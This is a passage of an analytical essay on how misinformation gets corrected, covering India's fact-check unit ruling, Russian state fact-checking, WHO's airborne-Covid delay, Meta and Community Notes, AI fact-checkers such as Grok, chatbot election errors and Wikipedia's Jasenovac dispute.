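In theory, a platform could still have kept a flagged post and defended it, but this would rarely have been worth the trouble. Suppose, using invented figures, that a post earns a platform 10 rupees in advertising, and keeping it after the unit has flagged it carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a lawsuit that costs 1 million rupees to fight. The expected cost is 100 rupees, ten times what the post earns, even if the platform is certain to win. Platforms get only a small share of the benefit from a true post, since most of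 it goes to readers. The post's author has the best evidence for it, but the challengers complained that the rule gave her no chance to defend it.

Justice Neela Gokhale, who heard the case with Patel, would have upheld the rule. She thought the challenge was premature because it relied on fears of misuse, according to Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union's appeal on IT Rules 2023*. She also thought a platform in doubt could consult the authorities or attach a disclaimer instead of removing a post. The two judges disagreed on every aspect of the case, according to Bombay High Court's *Kunal Kamra v Union of India* (2024), so a third judge, Atul Chandurkar, had to decide.

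On 20 September 2024 Chandurkar sided with Patel. Bar and Bench's *Five reasons why Bombay High Court struck down IT Rules Amendment* gives his reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The constitution protects free speech, but it contains no "right to the truth" that the state could enforce by restricting what people say.
2. The unit would judge claims about the government that controlled it. The chance to go to court afterwards was not an adequate safeguard.
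3. The rule did not define "fake", "false" or "misleading", so the unit had too much discretion and platforms would remove lawful posts to be safe.
4. The same statement could appear in a printed newspaper without any such check, and nothing justified the difference.
5. The court could not save the rule by ignoring the word "misleading", because that would amount to rewriting it.

The fourth reason is the weakest. Gokhale had answered that online posts travel further than print, which is true and could justify treating them somewhat differently. The second reason applies most widely, and it does not depend on who or what does the checking. If the government had replaced the unit's staff with an AI system, it would still have been judging posts about its own affairs from its own records, and it could have flagged far more of them in a day.

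The ruling removed the penalty but left the government's publicity agency free to keep publishing fact-checks, which platforms and readers could weigh against other evidence. Citizens could still draw on the government's knowledge of its own business and read posts that contradicted it.

Gokhale was right that nobody had seen the rule misused, since it never took effect. The government named the Press Information Bureau's unit as the official checker in March 2024, and the Supreme Court of India (2024) suspended the appointment the same month. The case is evidence about the rule's design, but it cannot show how officials would have behaved. Even if the rule had taken effect, misuse would have been hard to prove, because platforms have no reason to publicise the posts they quietly remove, and posts that people decide not to write leave no record.

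### Appeals and takedown orders up to late 2026

The government appealed in December 2024. On 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but refused to suspend the High Court's ruling, so the unit remained without its legal powers. Chief Justice Surya Kant said that false content could be dangerous and harm public institutions, and that any regulation would need clearly defined safeguards. The court plans to set out its own principles on online misinformation, which might let the government try again with a narrower rule.

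The safeguards will be hard to define. According to The Wire, when the challengers asked in court who decides what is fake or misleading, the government replied, "when we see it, we know it is fake". Officials can often recognize a crude forgery this way, but that answer does not help a platform predict whether they will object to a post about unemployment.

Officials can also target posts without calling them false. Section 79(3)(b) of the same law lets them notify a platform that a post is unlawful, and they send many of these notices through a government portal called Sahyog. Singh (2026), in *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'*, reports that officials use this power to force posts down with little transparency or legal recourse. This may be worse for error correction than an official fact-check, because a published verdict of "false" at least shows people what the government disputes and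 lets them respond.

The social media company X challenged these notices and lost in the Karnataka High Court. It appealed, but on 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court paused the appeal while it considered a government request to hear the takedown cases itself, alongside the fact-check case (The Tech Trace, *Edition 34*). The government says the cases raise the same questions. The Tech Trace disagrees, because the fact-check rule restricted what users could post, while the takedown rule governs how platforms must remove unlawful posts. In September the Bombay High Court adjourned Kamra's own challenge to Sahyog without setting a new date (Benwal, 2026, *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*).

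Webindia123's *Youth Congress leader moves Delhi HC against IT rules provision* (2026) reports on a November 2026 case in which Manu Jain, an official in the youth wing of the opposition Congress party, challenged a rule requiring platforms to use automated tools to find and block content that a legal order has already restricted. The petition alleges that Meta restricted posts about Rahul Gandhi, a leader of the party. This is one side's allegation in a new case. Whether or not it is true, the rule means that software can extend a mistaken order to every copy of a post, perhaps including copies that people share to dispute the order. Reversing the mistake would then mean finding and restoring all of them.

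### Russia's fact-checkers and chatbots

India's government defended its rule in court against the country's editors and lost. In Russia, by contrast, Asmolov writes that state-backed projects have taken over the language and methods of fact-checking. War on Fakes, a project with its own Telegram channels, endorses claims that fit the official account of the war in Ukraine and dismisses opposing ones as manipulation. Asmolov bases this on academic research by Tuters and Noordenbos.

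A biased checker of this kind does not have to publish anything false. It can expose a real forgery from the other side every day and never examine a claim by its own side. Asmolov gives an Iranian example in which regime-linked fact-checkers pointed to AI-altered protest images and argued that the protests were staged. They were right that the images were altered, but this does not show that the protests were staged. A test of an official fact-checker therefore has to cover which claims it checks as well as whether its verdicts are right.

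Some of these projects ask the public for help. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the state-sponsored project Coronafake had users collect news reports that contradicted official accounts, including the official casualty figures. Users reported statements much as they would in normal error correction, except that the project treated disagreement with the state as the error. Another state-backed site, Lapsha.Media, lets users post their analysis of supposed fakes. Asmolov accepts that outsiders can hardly measure how many people take part.

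Russia also sponsors the Global Fact-Checking Network, whose name resembles that of the International Fact-Checking Network, an established professional body. Andrey Kondrashov, head of the state news agency TASS, told a forum in Beijing that the network uses AI to identify false information and trace its source. Kondrashov was describing his own side's technology, and Asmolov sensibly treats the claim as a sign of what Russia wants to build rather than proof that the system works.

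The evidence on Russian chatbots comes from the press. In January 2025 Meduza, an independent Russian news site that publishes from abroad, tested GigaChat and YandexGPT, the country's two best-known models. Asmolov reports that both heavily censored answers about the war and Chinese domestic politics, often refusing to answer on the grounds that a topic was temporarily restricted or that the model was neutral. Journalists' tests like this one rarely repeat a question many times, and both models have probably changed since. Even so, the refusals resemble those that more systematic tests have found in Chinese models.

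Asmolov also writes that Chinese models, in turn, restrict discussion of Russian politics. They may restrict it less than he suggests, because Meduza's own headline called China's DeepSeek "fairly straightforward" about the war in Ukraine.

According to Asmolov, the Russian government has recently begun drafting a law to ban Western models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for users in Russia. He gives no source for this, and a draft may change or fail. If it passed, the ban would probably do more harm than GigaChat's refusals to answer questions about the war, because Russians can now put those questions to a foreign model, if they can reach one, and the ban would remove that option.

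### BRICS models and a chatbot from sixty organisations

Asmolov, citing his own research, reports that the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called for national models in declarations adopted in Russia in 2024 and in Brazil in 2025. He says the declarations present national AI as a way to counter Western dominance and as a moral safeguard against unequal knowledge and the loss of cultural differences.

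The declaration asks for national models without saying who may contest their answers, so it suits both the Indian and Chinese governments but could lead to very different systems. In India, a comedian was able to take the government to court over its fact-checkers and win, whereas a company in China must satisfy the state's censors before it can launch a chatbot.

In 2025 a coalition of sixty independent fact-checking organisations launched the Global Fact-Check Chatbot, a free service (Fact Crescendo, *Global Fact‑Check Chatbot*). It searches a shared database of more than 600,000 published fact-checks from over 58 countries, which the organisations update daily, and writes its answer from what it finds. A component that Fact Crescendo calls a "planner-evaluator" rechecks the sources before the chatbot replies. The organisations belong to professional networks such as the International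 Fact-Checking Network and its European counterpart.

No government chooses these sources, and no platform loses its legal protection for ignoring an answer. The members work under many governments, so one state would struggle to pressure them all. A fact-checker in one country can publish what would get a colleague elsewhere into trouble, and users in both countries can find it.

A chatbot that searches existing fact-checks is little help with a rumour too new to have been checked. It covers a country well only if somebody there has had the money and freedom to check claims, so its coverage will tend to be weakest where official fact-checkers have the fewest rivals. It could also match a user's question to an old article about a similar but different claim, and confidently give the wrong verdict. Fact Crescendo calls the answers trustworthy but gives no test results, so we can't assume the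 chatbot is more accurate than AIFA. Its advantage is that people outside government write the fact-checks it uses and can correct them.

### Would national systems produce incompatible facts?

Asmolov objects to national models because he predicts they would generate "incompatible truths". He thinks this could happen even among democracies, if each builds its own assumptions into its model. His article is a commentary and does not test this prediction, but there is other relevant evidence.

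Models contradict one another on some political questions, such as who owns a disputed territory or whether China is a democracy. But governments already disagreed on these subjects, and state newspapers and school textbooks spread incompatible accounts of them long before chatbots existed. There is much less reason to expect national models to differ on the dose of a common medicine, because no government gains from getting it wrong.

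Many of the reported differences are also refusals to answer. When GigaChat declines to discuss the war, its user gets no information, rather than a Russian claim that contradicts a Ukrainian one. People in different countries may then have different gaps in their knowledge, which is a milder form of fragmentation than Asmolov predicts but still keeps errors from being discovered.

A single global model wouldn't guarantee a common set of facts either, because commercial models' answers already vary with the language of the question. Two people on opposite sides of a border could ask the same chatbot about a dispute in their own languages and get different accounts.

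The opposite worry is that everyone in the world might rely on one source and share its mistakes. National systems are better only if people can compare them. Suppose each country's system is wrong on 10 per cent of questions, and the mistakes are unrelated. If someone asks both her own country's system and a foreign one, the foreign system will be right in nine out of ten cases where her own is wrong, and the disagreement will warn her. If her government bans foreign systems, she gets no such warning and is no better off than if the whole world used one system that was wrong 10 per cent of the time.

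Comparing a national chatbot with a foreign one can be more valuable when governments steer their chatbots. A government that does this mostly wants to protect its own reputation, so a foreign chatbot is most useful on the subjects where the national one is least reliable. A Russian model could in principle tell Chinese users what Chinese models leave out. But if Russian models also avoid Chinese politics, as Meduza found, that benefit disappears, and having two national models instead of one adds little for the citizens of either country.

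A single correction to one global source would still reach everybody, as with any central source, but only if the operator hears about the mistake and accepts it. A company in California has little reason to resist correcting a Malaysian bus timetable, but it may take a long time to learn of the error. Several systems that people can freely compare are safer than either one global system or a set of national systems in countries that block foreign ones.

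But free access alone is not enough. Nearly half of the Beijing students given free tools for reading censored news never used them. Disagreement can also drive people apart instead of prompting them to check the facts. Asmolov cites his own research with Logunova, which found that announcements of unfriending on Russian-speaking social media rose sharply during arguments about what had really happened. People who cut off friends for contradicting the official account lose someone who might have corrected them.

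As a remedy, Asmolov proposes that AI systems show several accounts side by side, separating verifiable facts from disputed interpretations and the assumptions behind them. He describes this as exploratory and largely untested. The experiment on disputed territories suggests that it needs care, since pooling the rival states' articles lowered agreement with the answer key. A chatbot might do better if it kept the facts separate from the interpretations and assumptions. On Crimea, it could state as fact that Russia has controlled the peninsula since 2014, and then say who calls this an annexation, who calls it a reunification, and on what grounds.

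## Platform fact-checking, from official health advice to AI replies

The public record shows when official advice on Covid-19 changed, so we can measure how long an official mistake lasted. On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced on social media that Covid-19 was not airborne. It first applied the word "airborne" to the virus on 23 December 2021 (Lewis, 2022, *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne*). The correction took nearly 21 months.

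### Why WHO took so long to say "airborne"

Some experts were already saying in February 2020 that the virus spread through the air, as MacBride notes in *Overconfidence kills*. In July 2020 the physicist Lidia Morawska and the aerosol researcher Donald Milton published an appeal to health authorities, which 239 scientists supported. WHO then accepted that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. But it did not add airborne transmission to its official document on how the virus spreads until December 2021, according to Nogrady (2024). Soumya Swaminathan, WHO's chief scientist during the pandemic, said in November 2022 that WHO should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier, based on the evidence it had at the time.

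The delay therefore came at the acceptance step. Under the earlier formula for how long errors last, a weekly chance of acceptance of about 1 per cent would give an error a life of 91 weeks, however many people saw it. One case cannot establish the rate, but more objectors would probably have made little difference.

Trish Greenhalgh, a health researcher at Oxford, told Lewis that WHO's advisers on infection control relied on their medical training and on medicine's dominant view of how respiratory diseases spread. Their mistakes were therefore not independent, so adding more advisers with the same training would not have helped. Peter Sandman, an expert on risk communication, thought WHO was slow to change its position and then unwilling to say openly that it had. He believed health bodies feared losing credibility if they admitted a mistake.

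The epidemiologist May Chu defended WHO by saying that it tends to be conservative to avoid publishing information that later proves wrong. That is a good reason to say little while the evidence is uncertain. But in March 2020 WHO flatly denied a claim it did not know to be false, when a cautious statement would have said that scientists disagreed.

Early official advice focused on handwashing, cleaning surfaces and keeping a distance far more than on masks and ventilation. Nogrady reports that some researchers say recognizing airborne spread earlier could have saved lives. This is plausible but hard to quantify because many governments recommended masks before WHO changed its wording. WHO's eventual correction was easy to miss because it was an edit to a web page. In March 2022, Al Jazeera's *Two years of COVID* still complained that WHO had not cleared up the confusion.

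An official chatbot that retrieved only WHO's pages would have repeated the mistake until those pages changed. The objectors could make their case because journals and newspapers published them.

### Facebook's ban on "man-made" claims

Facebook also removed posts that contradicted an official position. On 8 February 2021 it expanded its list of banned claims about Covid-19 and vaccines, as Rosen (2020) records in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed*, a company page that Facebook kept revising. The additions included the claim that the virus was man-made. Facebook said it had consulted health organisations, including WHO, and that they had "debunked" the claim, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Facebook ends ban on posts claiming COVID-19 is man-made*.

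Facebook's ban on posts calling the coronavirus man-made lasted 107 days. The company lifted it on 26 May 2021, citing "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19" and advice from public health experts. On the same day, President Joe Biden said that US intelligence agencies were pursuing rival theories, as Cyprus Mail's *Facebook no longer removes posts calling the coronavirus man-made* (2021) reports.

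Nobody had established where the virus came from, but officials had come to see the question as open, and Facebook followed them, as it had in February. Its reversal showed that it had treated an unsettled official judgement as settled, not that the claim was true. While the ban lasted, users could do little to reopen the question on Facebook because the company deleted their posts arguing about it.

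The wider policy has a serious defence. According to Associated Press (2021), the same list banned false claims that vaccines did not work or were toxic. People were deciding that winter whether to get vaccinated, and a company that waited for every investigation to finish would have left these claims up in the meantime.

The defence is much stronger for the vaccine claims than for the claim about the virus's origin. Someone who believes a vaccine is toxic may refuse it and die, whereas believing that the virus came from a laboratory gives people no obvious reason to take fewer precautions, though it could feed hostility towards Chinese people. So even if 19 of 20 claims on a list are false, the company still has to consider, for each one, what harm it prevents by removing the claim and what it loses if the official view turns out to be wrong.

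In July 2022, Facebook's parent company, Meta, asked the Oversight Board whether it still needed to police Covid-19 posts so strictly. The company worried that a single policy had to suit countries with very different vaccination rates (Fortune, 2022). WHO can revise its advice for each country, but a platform that turns the advice into a worldwide rule may keep enforcing it where it no longer fits.

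### Meta's outside fact-checkers

For most other false claims, Meta relied on outside fact-checkers. From 2016 it paid organisations, certified by the International Fact-Checking Network, to choose posts and rate them. If they rated a post false, Meta showed it to fewer people and added a label linking to the fact-checker's article. The fact-checkers could not delete posts, and publishers could appeal a rating to the organisation that gave it. Posts by politicians were exempt, so the programme offered little protection against false claims by ministers and candidates.

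This arrangement made errors easier to correct than the ban on "man-made" claims did. The post usually stayed up, and readers could compare it with a signed article that gave reasons. Different organisations in many countries did the checking, and no government appointed them.

Research on fact-checking in general suggests that it works but has side effects. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reviews experiments in several countries in which corrections reduced belief in false claims, and others in which warning labels also reduced sharing. But in one experiment, labelling some false headlines made people think the unlabelled ones were more accurate. In another, fact-checks and similar measures made people doubt true information as well.

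Professional fact-checkers also rarely confirm that a doubted claim is true. Wack and Warren calculated that 39 fact-checking organisations rated only 8 per cent of the claims they assessed between 1995 and 2025 as "true". The share fell from 13 per cent in 2015–2018 to 5 per cent in 2022–2024. Wisconsin Watch, which answers questions from readers, was an exception at almost 74 per cent. Other organisations pick claims they suspect are false, so their low share does not show bias against true claims. But people who wrongly doubt a true statement get little help from these organisations.

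Fact-checkers also disagree with one another. According to Wack and Warren, Renault and colleagues hired three professionals to rate 188 posts that X users had asked AI systems to check, and the professionals agreed 59.3 per cent of the time. This suggests that some publishers would have received a different rating from a different fact-checker, but it is not an error rate for Meta's programme, whose partners chose which posts to rate.

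Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, ended the programme in the United States on 7 January 2025, saying that the fact-checkers were too politically biased. Hegemann recounts that Zuckerberg announced a system in which users flag misleading posts instead. The disagreement among professionals shows that their ratings involved judgement, which can be biased, but disagreement would also be expected if the posts were simply hard to rate.

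### How Community Notes selects a note

Zuckerberg's model was Community Notes on X, which began as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, usually with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

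Nobody asks the volunteers about their politics. The software infers each person's viewpoint from past ratings, using a model of roughly this form:

rating ≈ μ + b<sub>u</sub> + b<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub> × f<sub>n</sub>

Here μ is the average rating, b<sub>u</sub> is how generous the rater generally is, f<sub>u</sub> is the rater's viewpoint and f<sub>n</sub> is the note's slant. The product f<sub>u</sub> × f<sub>n</sub> captures support that people give because a note suits their side. The remaining term, b<sub>n</sub>, is the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint, and X displays the note if b<sub>n</sub> is high enough. The software pulls b<sub>n</sub> towards zero when there are few ratings, so the approval of three or four people is not enough to get a note displayed. The inferred viewpoint closely tracks the political left and right, according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li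 and Bakker, 2026).

Suppose that 80 of 100 raters lean one way and 20 the other. All of the 80 and none of the 20 like one note, while 60 per cent of each group like a second. The first note would win a simple vote by 80 per cent to 60. The software ranks the second note higher because it attributes most of the first note's support to that note's slant.

A government could not get a false note displayed just by sending loyal supporters to vote for it, because the software would detect that they vote alike. X also publishes the ratings and the software, so outsiders can check the results. But requiring agreement between opposing sides does not protect against a mistake that both sides share. In April 2020, for example, a note citing WHO against an aerosol scientist could easily have satisfied raters of every political view.

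The requirement can also block accurate notes that one side dislikes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, found that X displayed 5.7 per cent of the political notes that people wrote, compared with 11.2 per cent of those about celebrities and entertainment. At least part of the gap probably comes from the difficulty of getting both sides to agree, though volunteers may also write worse notes about politics.

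The notes that do appear seem to be accurate and useful. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) are members of X's own team, but in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* they cite academic studies by others. In one, 97 per cent of the notes examined on Covid-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. In another, reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared.

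### Late notes, missing notes and borrowed sources

Most doubtful posts never get a note. Wack and Warren collected 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Volunteers had written at least one note on 15.6 per cent of them, but X displayed a note on only 3.3 per cent. Posts with a displayed note had 5.3 per cent of all the likes, so popular posts were slightly more likely to have one. The typical displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after somebody first asked Grok about the post. By then, many of the post's eventual viewers had probably already seen it.

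Part of the gap arises because X's software never displays notes saying that a post is accurate, though volunteers can write them. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in this sample, and raters marked them as helpful more often than notes calling a post misleading (60.6 versus 50.0 per cent). X says it plans to display them eventually. Wack and Warren could find the rule because the code is public, unlike America.gov's settings.

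Community Notes also depends on the professional fact-checkers it is supposed to replace. Miller and colleagues cite research showing that notes on previously documented falsehoods are twice as likely to cite a fact-checking organisation as another source. A volunteer can write a note in ten minutes by linking to an investigation that took a journalist several days, but someone has to pay for that investigation. When Meta stopped paying fact-checkers in the United States and chose Community Notes instead, it may therefore have weakened the supply of evidence for those notes.

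R Street found more than 3,500 direct citations of US statistical agencies in notes that disputed a factual claim. In these cases, the government supplies evidence without deciding the verdict, because people with different politics judge whether the figures answer the claim.

### AI systems that write the notes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI systems write notes while only people rated them. X admitted the first AI writers in September 2025. Their share grew quickly:

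| Period | Share of displayed notes |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% a day |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | All AI writers together wrote 13.9% |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% |
| 2–29 June 2026 | X's own AI writer wrote 52% |

*The figures come from Columbia Journalism Review, R Street Institute, Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* and Miller and colleagues, in that order.*

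X's own AI note writer starts with posts that users have questioned or asked for a note on. One model predicts which of these posts are likely to end up with a displayed note. Two versions of Grok then search for evidence and draft notes, and other models reject drafts that raters probably would not find helpful. Once a note is up for rating, the software checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if it seems likely to fail.

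This has increased the supply of corrections. Miller and colleagues report that X displayed 86 per cent more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier. In June, 42 per cent of the posts with a displayed note had no human-written note. People were still needed, because another 30 per cent had only human-written notes.

Li and Bakker tested the quality of AI notes by running their own AI note writer on X for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher. The advantage shrank among people with stronger views, especially on the right. X displayed 13 per cent of the AI notes and 18 per cent of the human notes, but the human notes usually came first and so collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on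 a post, the AI notes scored better, although the difference in how many would have qualified for display could have been due to chance.

These ratings measure whether people found a note helpful, which is related to accuracy but not the same. X's writer learns from past ratings and filters out drafts that resemble recent failures. If raters tend to reject accurate notes on some subject, the writer will stop proposing them, and the volunteers won't be able to reconsider.

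The other concern is concentration. In 2024 the most productive 7.5 per cent of authors wrote half of the helpful notes, according to Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk*. At least 30,000 people were writing notes each month, so that group numbered more than 2,000. By June 2026 a single system belonging to X's owner wrote half. Asmolov warns that the move from crowds to AI concentrates power in opaque systems, which then define what is credible. Community Notes is less exposed to this risk than most, because people still approve every note and X has published the system's code. But the system also selects which of the posts it receives get a note, and raters can only approve corrections that have been proposed.

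AI may also be driving volunteers away. *@Grok Is This True?*, a working paper by Renault and colleagues, reports that the number of proposed notes fell substantially after Grok began answering questions on X in March 2025, but it does not claim that Grok caused the drop. In another working paper, Zhou and Hou found fewer note requests, contributors, notes and ratings than they projected would have occurred without Grok. Changes at X that the projection missed may explain part of this shortfall. R Street's data, which start six months later, show human output staying fairly stable, at about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month.

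### Grok's answers to "is this true?"

Asking Grok is much quicker than waiting for a Community Note. The typical answer in Wack and Warren's sample arrived 59 seconds after the question, and Grok answered about thirty questions for every post with a displayed note. Of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict, Grok called 51.4 per cent true, so it often provided confirmation, which Community Notes cannot display.

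The best measure of Grok's accuracy is a comparison with professional fact-checkers. In the February 2026 version of *@Grok Is This True?*, which used 100 posts, Grok's public replies agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 64.0 per cent of the time. In the September 2026 version, which used 188 posts, the rates were almost equal. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 per cent of the time.

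Grok now seems to differ from a professional fact-checker about as much as another professional would, at least on posts like these. The figures do not mean that Grok is wrong two times in five, because two fact-checkers who were each right 77 per cent of the time and never made the same mistake would agree on about 59 per cent of posts (0.77 × 0.77).

AI systems also disagree with each other. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6 per cent of the posts that both assessed in 2025, and opposite ratings to 13.6 per cent. Wack and Warren asked Perplexity to judge a sample of posts from early 2026 on which Grok had given a clear verdict. It agreed with 84 per cent of the "true" verdicts and 80 per cent of the "false" ones that it could resolve. Agreement may have been higher mostly because the sample left out Grok's mixed verdicts. Someone who asks two AI systems will still fairly often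 find a disagreement worth investigating.

Grok's answers are also hard to check because most don't identify a source. Only 30.4 per cent named or linked to one, while 59.8 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches and the rest gave no evidence. By contrast, every AI-written Community Note in R Street's data included at least one link. The difference probably comes from the rules for notes, since the same company makes Grok and the largest note writer.

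Grok's mistakes on X are public, so anyone can reply to a wrong answer and researchers can collect thousands of them. Neither is possible when a chatbot answers in private. But *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026), a study of 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025, found that Grok's answers typically reached only small audiences. This means a correct answer does little to inform everyone else who saw the false post.

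### Breaking news and the need for reporters

AI fact-checks are least reliable in the first hours of a war or disaster. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) documented inconsistent answers from Grok during the fighting of June 2025, and ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found a mixed record in the larger war that began in February 2026. In *Who gets Grokked the most*, Indicator considers Grok more right than wrong over many posts, but advises against relying on it for a single fast-moving story or an image from a conflict.

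AI systems need somebody to investigate a claim first. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested Grok and one of Google's Gemini models on false claims about images of a Jewish charity's ambulances. Both rejected the claims, citing checks that Full Fact had already published online. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a larger test of 15 language models on 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already assessed. Giving the models a curated collection of evidence was the most promising way to improve them. This supports having official systems retrieve evidence from such a collection, provided somebody keeps it up to date and includes evidence the government dislikes.

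AI systems do better with propaganda that journalists have already exposed. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports on a test by NPR, the US public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They asked chatbots and search engines about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and were less likely than search engines to repeat them unchallenged. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Someone who would otherwise use a search engine may therefore be better off with a chatbot.

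Yet the same systems often rely on state media for ordinary questions. In a May 2026 study by the company Forum AI, four leading chatbots cited state-controlled outlets in 35 per cent of their answers on foreign policy, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Citing an outlet does not mean endorsing it, and an answer about Chinese policy may need to quote a Chinese source. But readers need to know that a government controls the outlet, and a bare link often does not show this.

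### Questions about voting

Several groups tested chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The newest figures come from a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which NPR reported and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises. ISD, which studies extremism and disinformation, reported earlier tests in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). Forum AI also ran earlier tests, and Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) gives its results on elections. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides.

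| Reported by | Date | What the testers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot Mutiny | October 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate answers on how to vote | 13.9% |
| ISD | September 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate answers on how to vote | 12% |
| Bloomberg | May 2026 | Election answers with at least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Wilkins | November 2026 | Basic information wrong in voter guides | Up to 48% |

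The spread in these results does not show that chatbots became better or worse during the year. A long answer or a whole voter guide has more room for mistakes than a short answer about a deadline, and the 48 per cent is the worst result for any chatbot, not an average. Companies also dispute how testers access their models. OpenAI objected to Full Fact's tests because they used the developer interface (API), which does not behave exactly like the public version of ChatGPT.

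Many errors in these tests were harmless. In the October study, 5.9 per cent of answers contained mistakes that could mislead a voter, for example by making someone miss a deadline. ISD found that another 16 per cent of answers were incomplete or unclear. Even an answer with no false statements can omit an accepted form of identification, and a voter without a driving licence may then stay at home.

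Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. In the October study, Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting questions one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of NPR's findings. If the differences are real, a government that sends citizens to a single commercial chatbot could cause them to be misled much more or less often than average, depending on which one it picks.

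Testing each question once can miss errors too. For ten weeks, Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day, and *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* analyses the answers to 22 of those questions. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the main falsehoods about sensitive subjects such as asylum support. But some chatbots presented old rules as current, or presented the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all four nations. A well-maintained official system should be able to avoid these mistakes, because the government knows when it changes a rule and where the rule applies.

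Commercial chatbots could reduce the harm by sending people to the authority that sets the rule. States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT and Google's AI were becoming more accurate, but in its tests they directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. In the October study, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. A voter who trusted them could have missed the chance to register online or by post, though Michigan also lets people register in person up to and including election day.

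## Wikipedia as a source without a central authority

Wikipedia keeps the earlier versions of each article and shows which account made each change, so anyone can find out when a mistake first appeared and whether anyone else has questioned it. A voter who gets a wrong deadline from a chatbot cannot look this up. No editor-in-chief approves Wikipedia's text. The Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that hosts the encyclopedia, leaves its content almost entirely to volunteers, who also write and enforce most of the rules.

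### How editors settle a disputed sentence

Suppose an article says a dam displaced 2,000 people, and a reader has a report that puts the figure at 20,000. She can change the sentence immediately, and an editor who disagrees can undo her change just as quickly. English Wikipedia forbids an editor from undoing others' work on a page more than three times in 24 hours, so the two will soon have to argue on the talk page, the article's public discussion page.

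The argument then depends on sources. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) describes the main rules, which are that editors must be able to attribute information to reliable published sources and may not add their own unpublished analysis. The reader therefore can't settle the matter by saying that she grew up next to the dam. These rules keep out a lot of nonsense, but they also mean that Wikipedia has to wait for someone else to publish a correction. In April 2020, an editor who wanted an article to say that Covid-19 was airborne would have needed to cite published experts who disagreed with WHO.

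If the two still disagree, either can open a request for comment, which invites other editors' views, usually for about a month. An uninvolved editor then judges which side has the better case under the rules, which may not be the side with more supporters. Administrators, whom other editors choose, can lock a page or block a disruptive account but have no extra say over content. English Wikipedia's elected Arbitration Committee handles the worst disputes, but it normally rules on editors' behaviour rather than on content. No one in this system is responsible for declaring how many people the dam displaced.

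### The Jasenovac article

One of the longest disputes concerned the Croatian-language edition and its article on Jasenovac, a Second World War concentration camp run by the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as a Nazi puppet state. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2024), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, report that between 2017 and 2020 the article called the camp a "collection and labor camp". The article also gave the low death tolls of known deniers the same weight as historians' figures.

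The error in Croatian Wikipedia's account of Jasenovac was easy to notice. The English, German, French and Spanish editions all correctly called it a concentration and extermination camp, and in 2018 the news site Balkan Insight published an article about the Croatian version.

Editors who reported such errors on Croatian Wikipedia could lose their accounts. One administrator cited a rule against hate speech when blocking someone for pointing out the edition's far-right bias. Editors therefore took their complaints to Meta-Wiki, where volunteers from all the language editions discuss common problems. Smallbones (2021) reports in *Croatian Wikipedia* that editors had been complaining about the administrators since about 2007.

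In November 2020 a request for comment on Meta-Wiki, outside the edition itself, ended with the edition's leading administrator banned from all Wikimedia sites. The participants judged his conduct, which included running many fake accounts, and did not rule on the wording of any article. But once he and his allies had lost power, other editors could start replacing the text. They had not finished by June 2021.

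Anyone who checked the public record and the talk pages could see the error, but it lasted for years because the people who had to accept the correction were the ones defending the error. WHO's delay over airborne spread also came at the stage of accepting a correction.

### How a small group kept control

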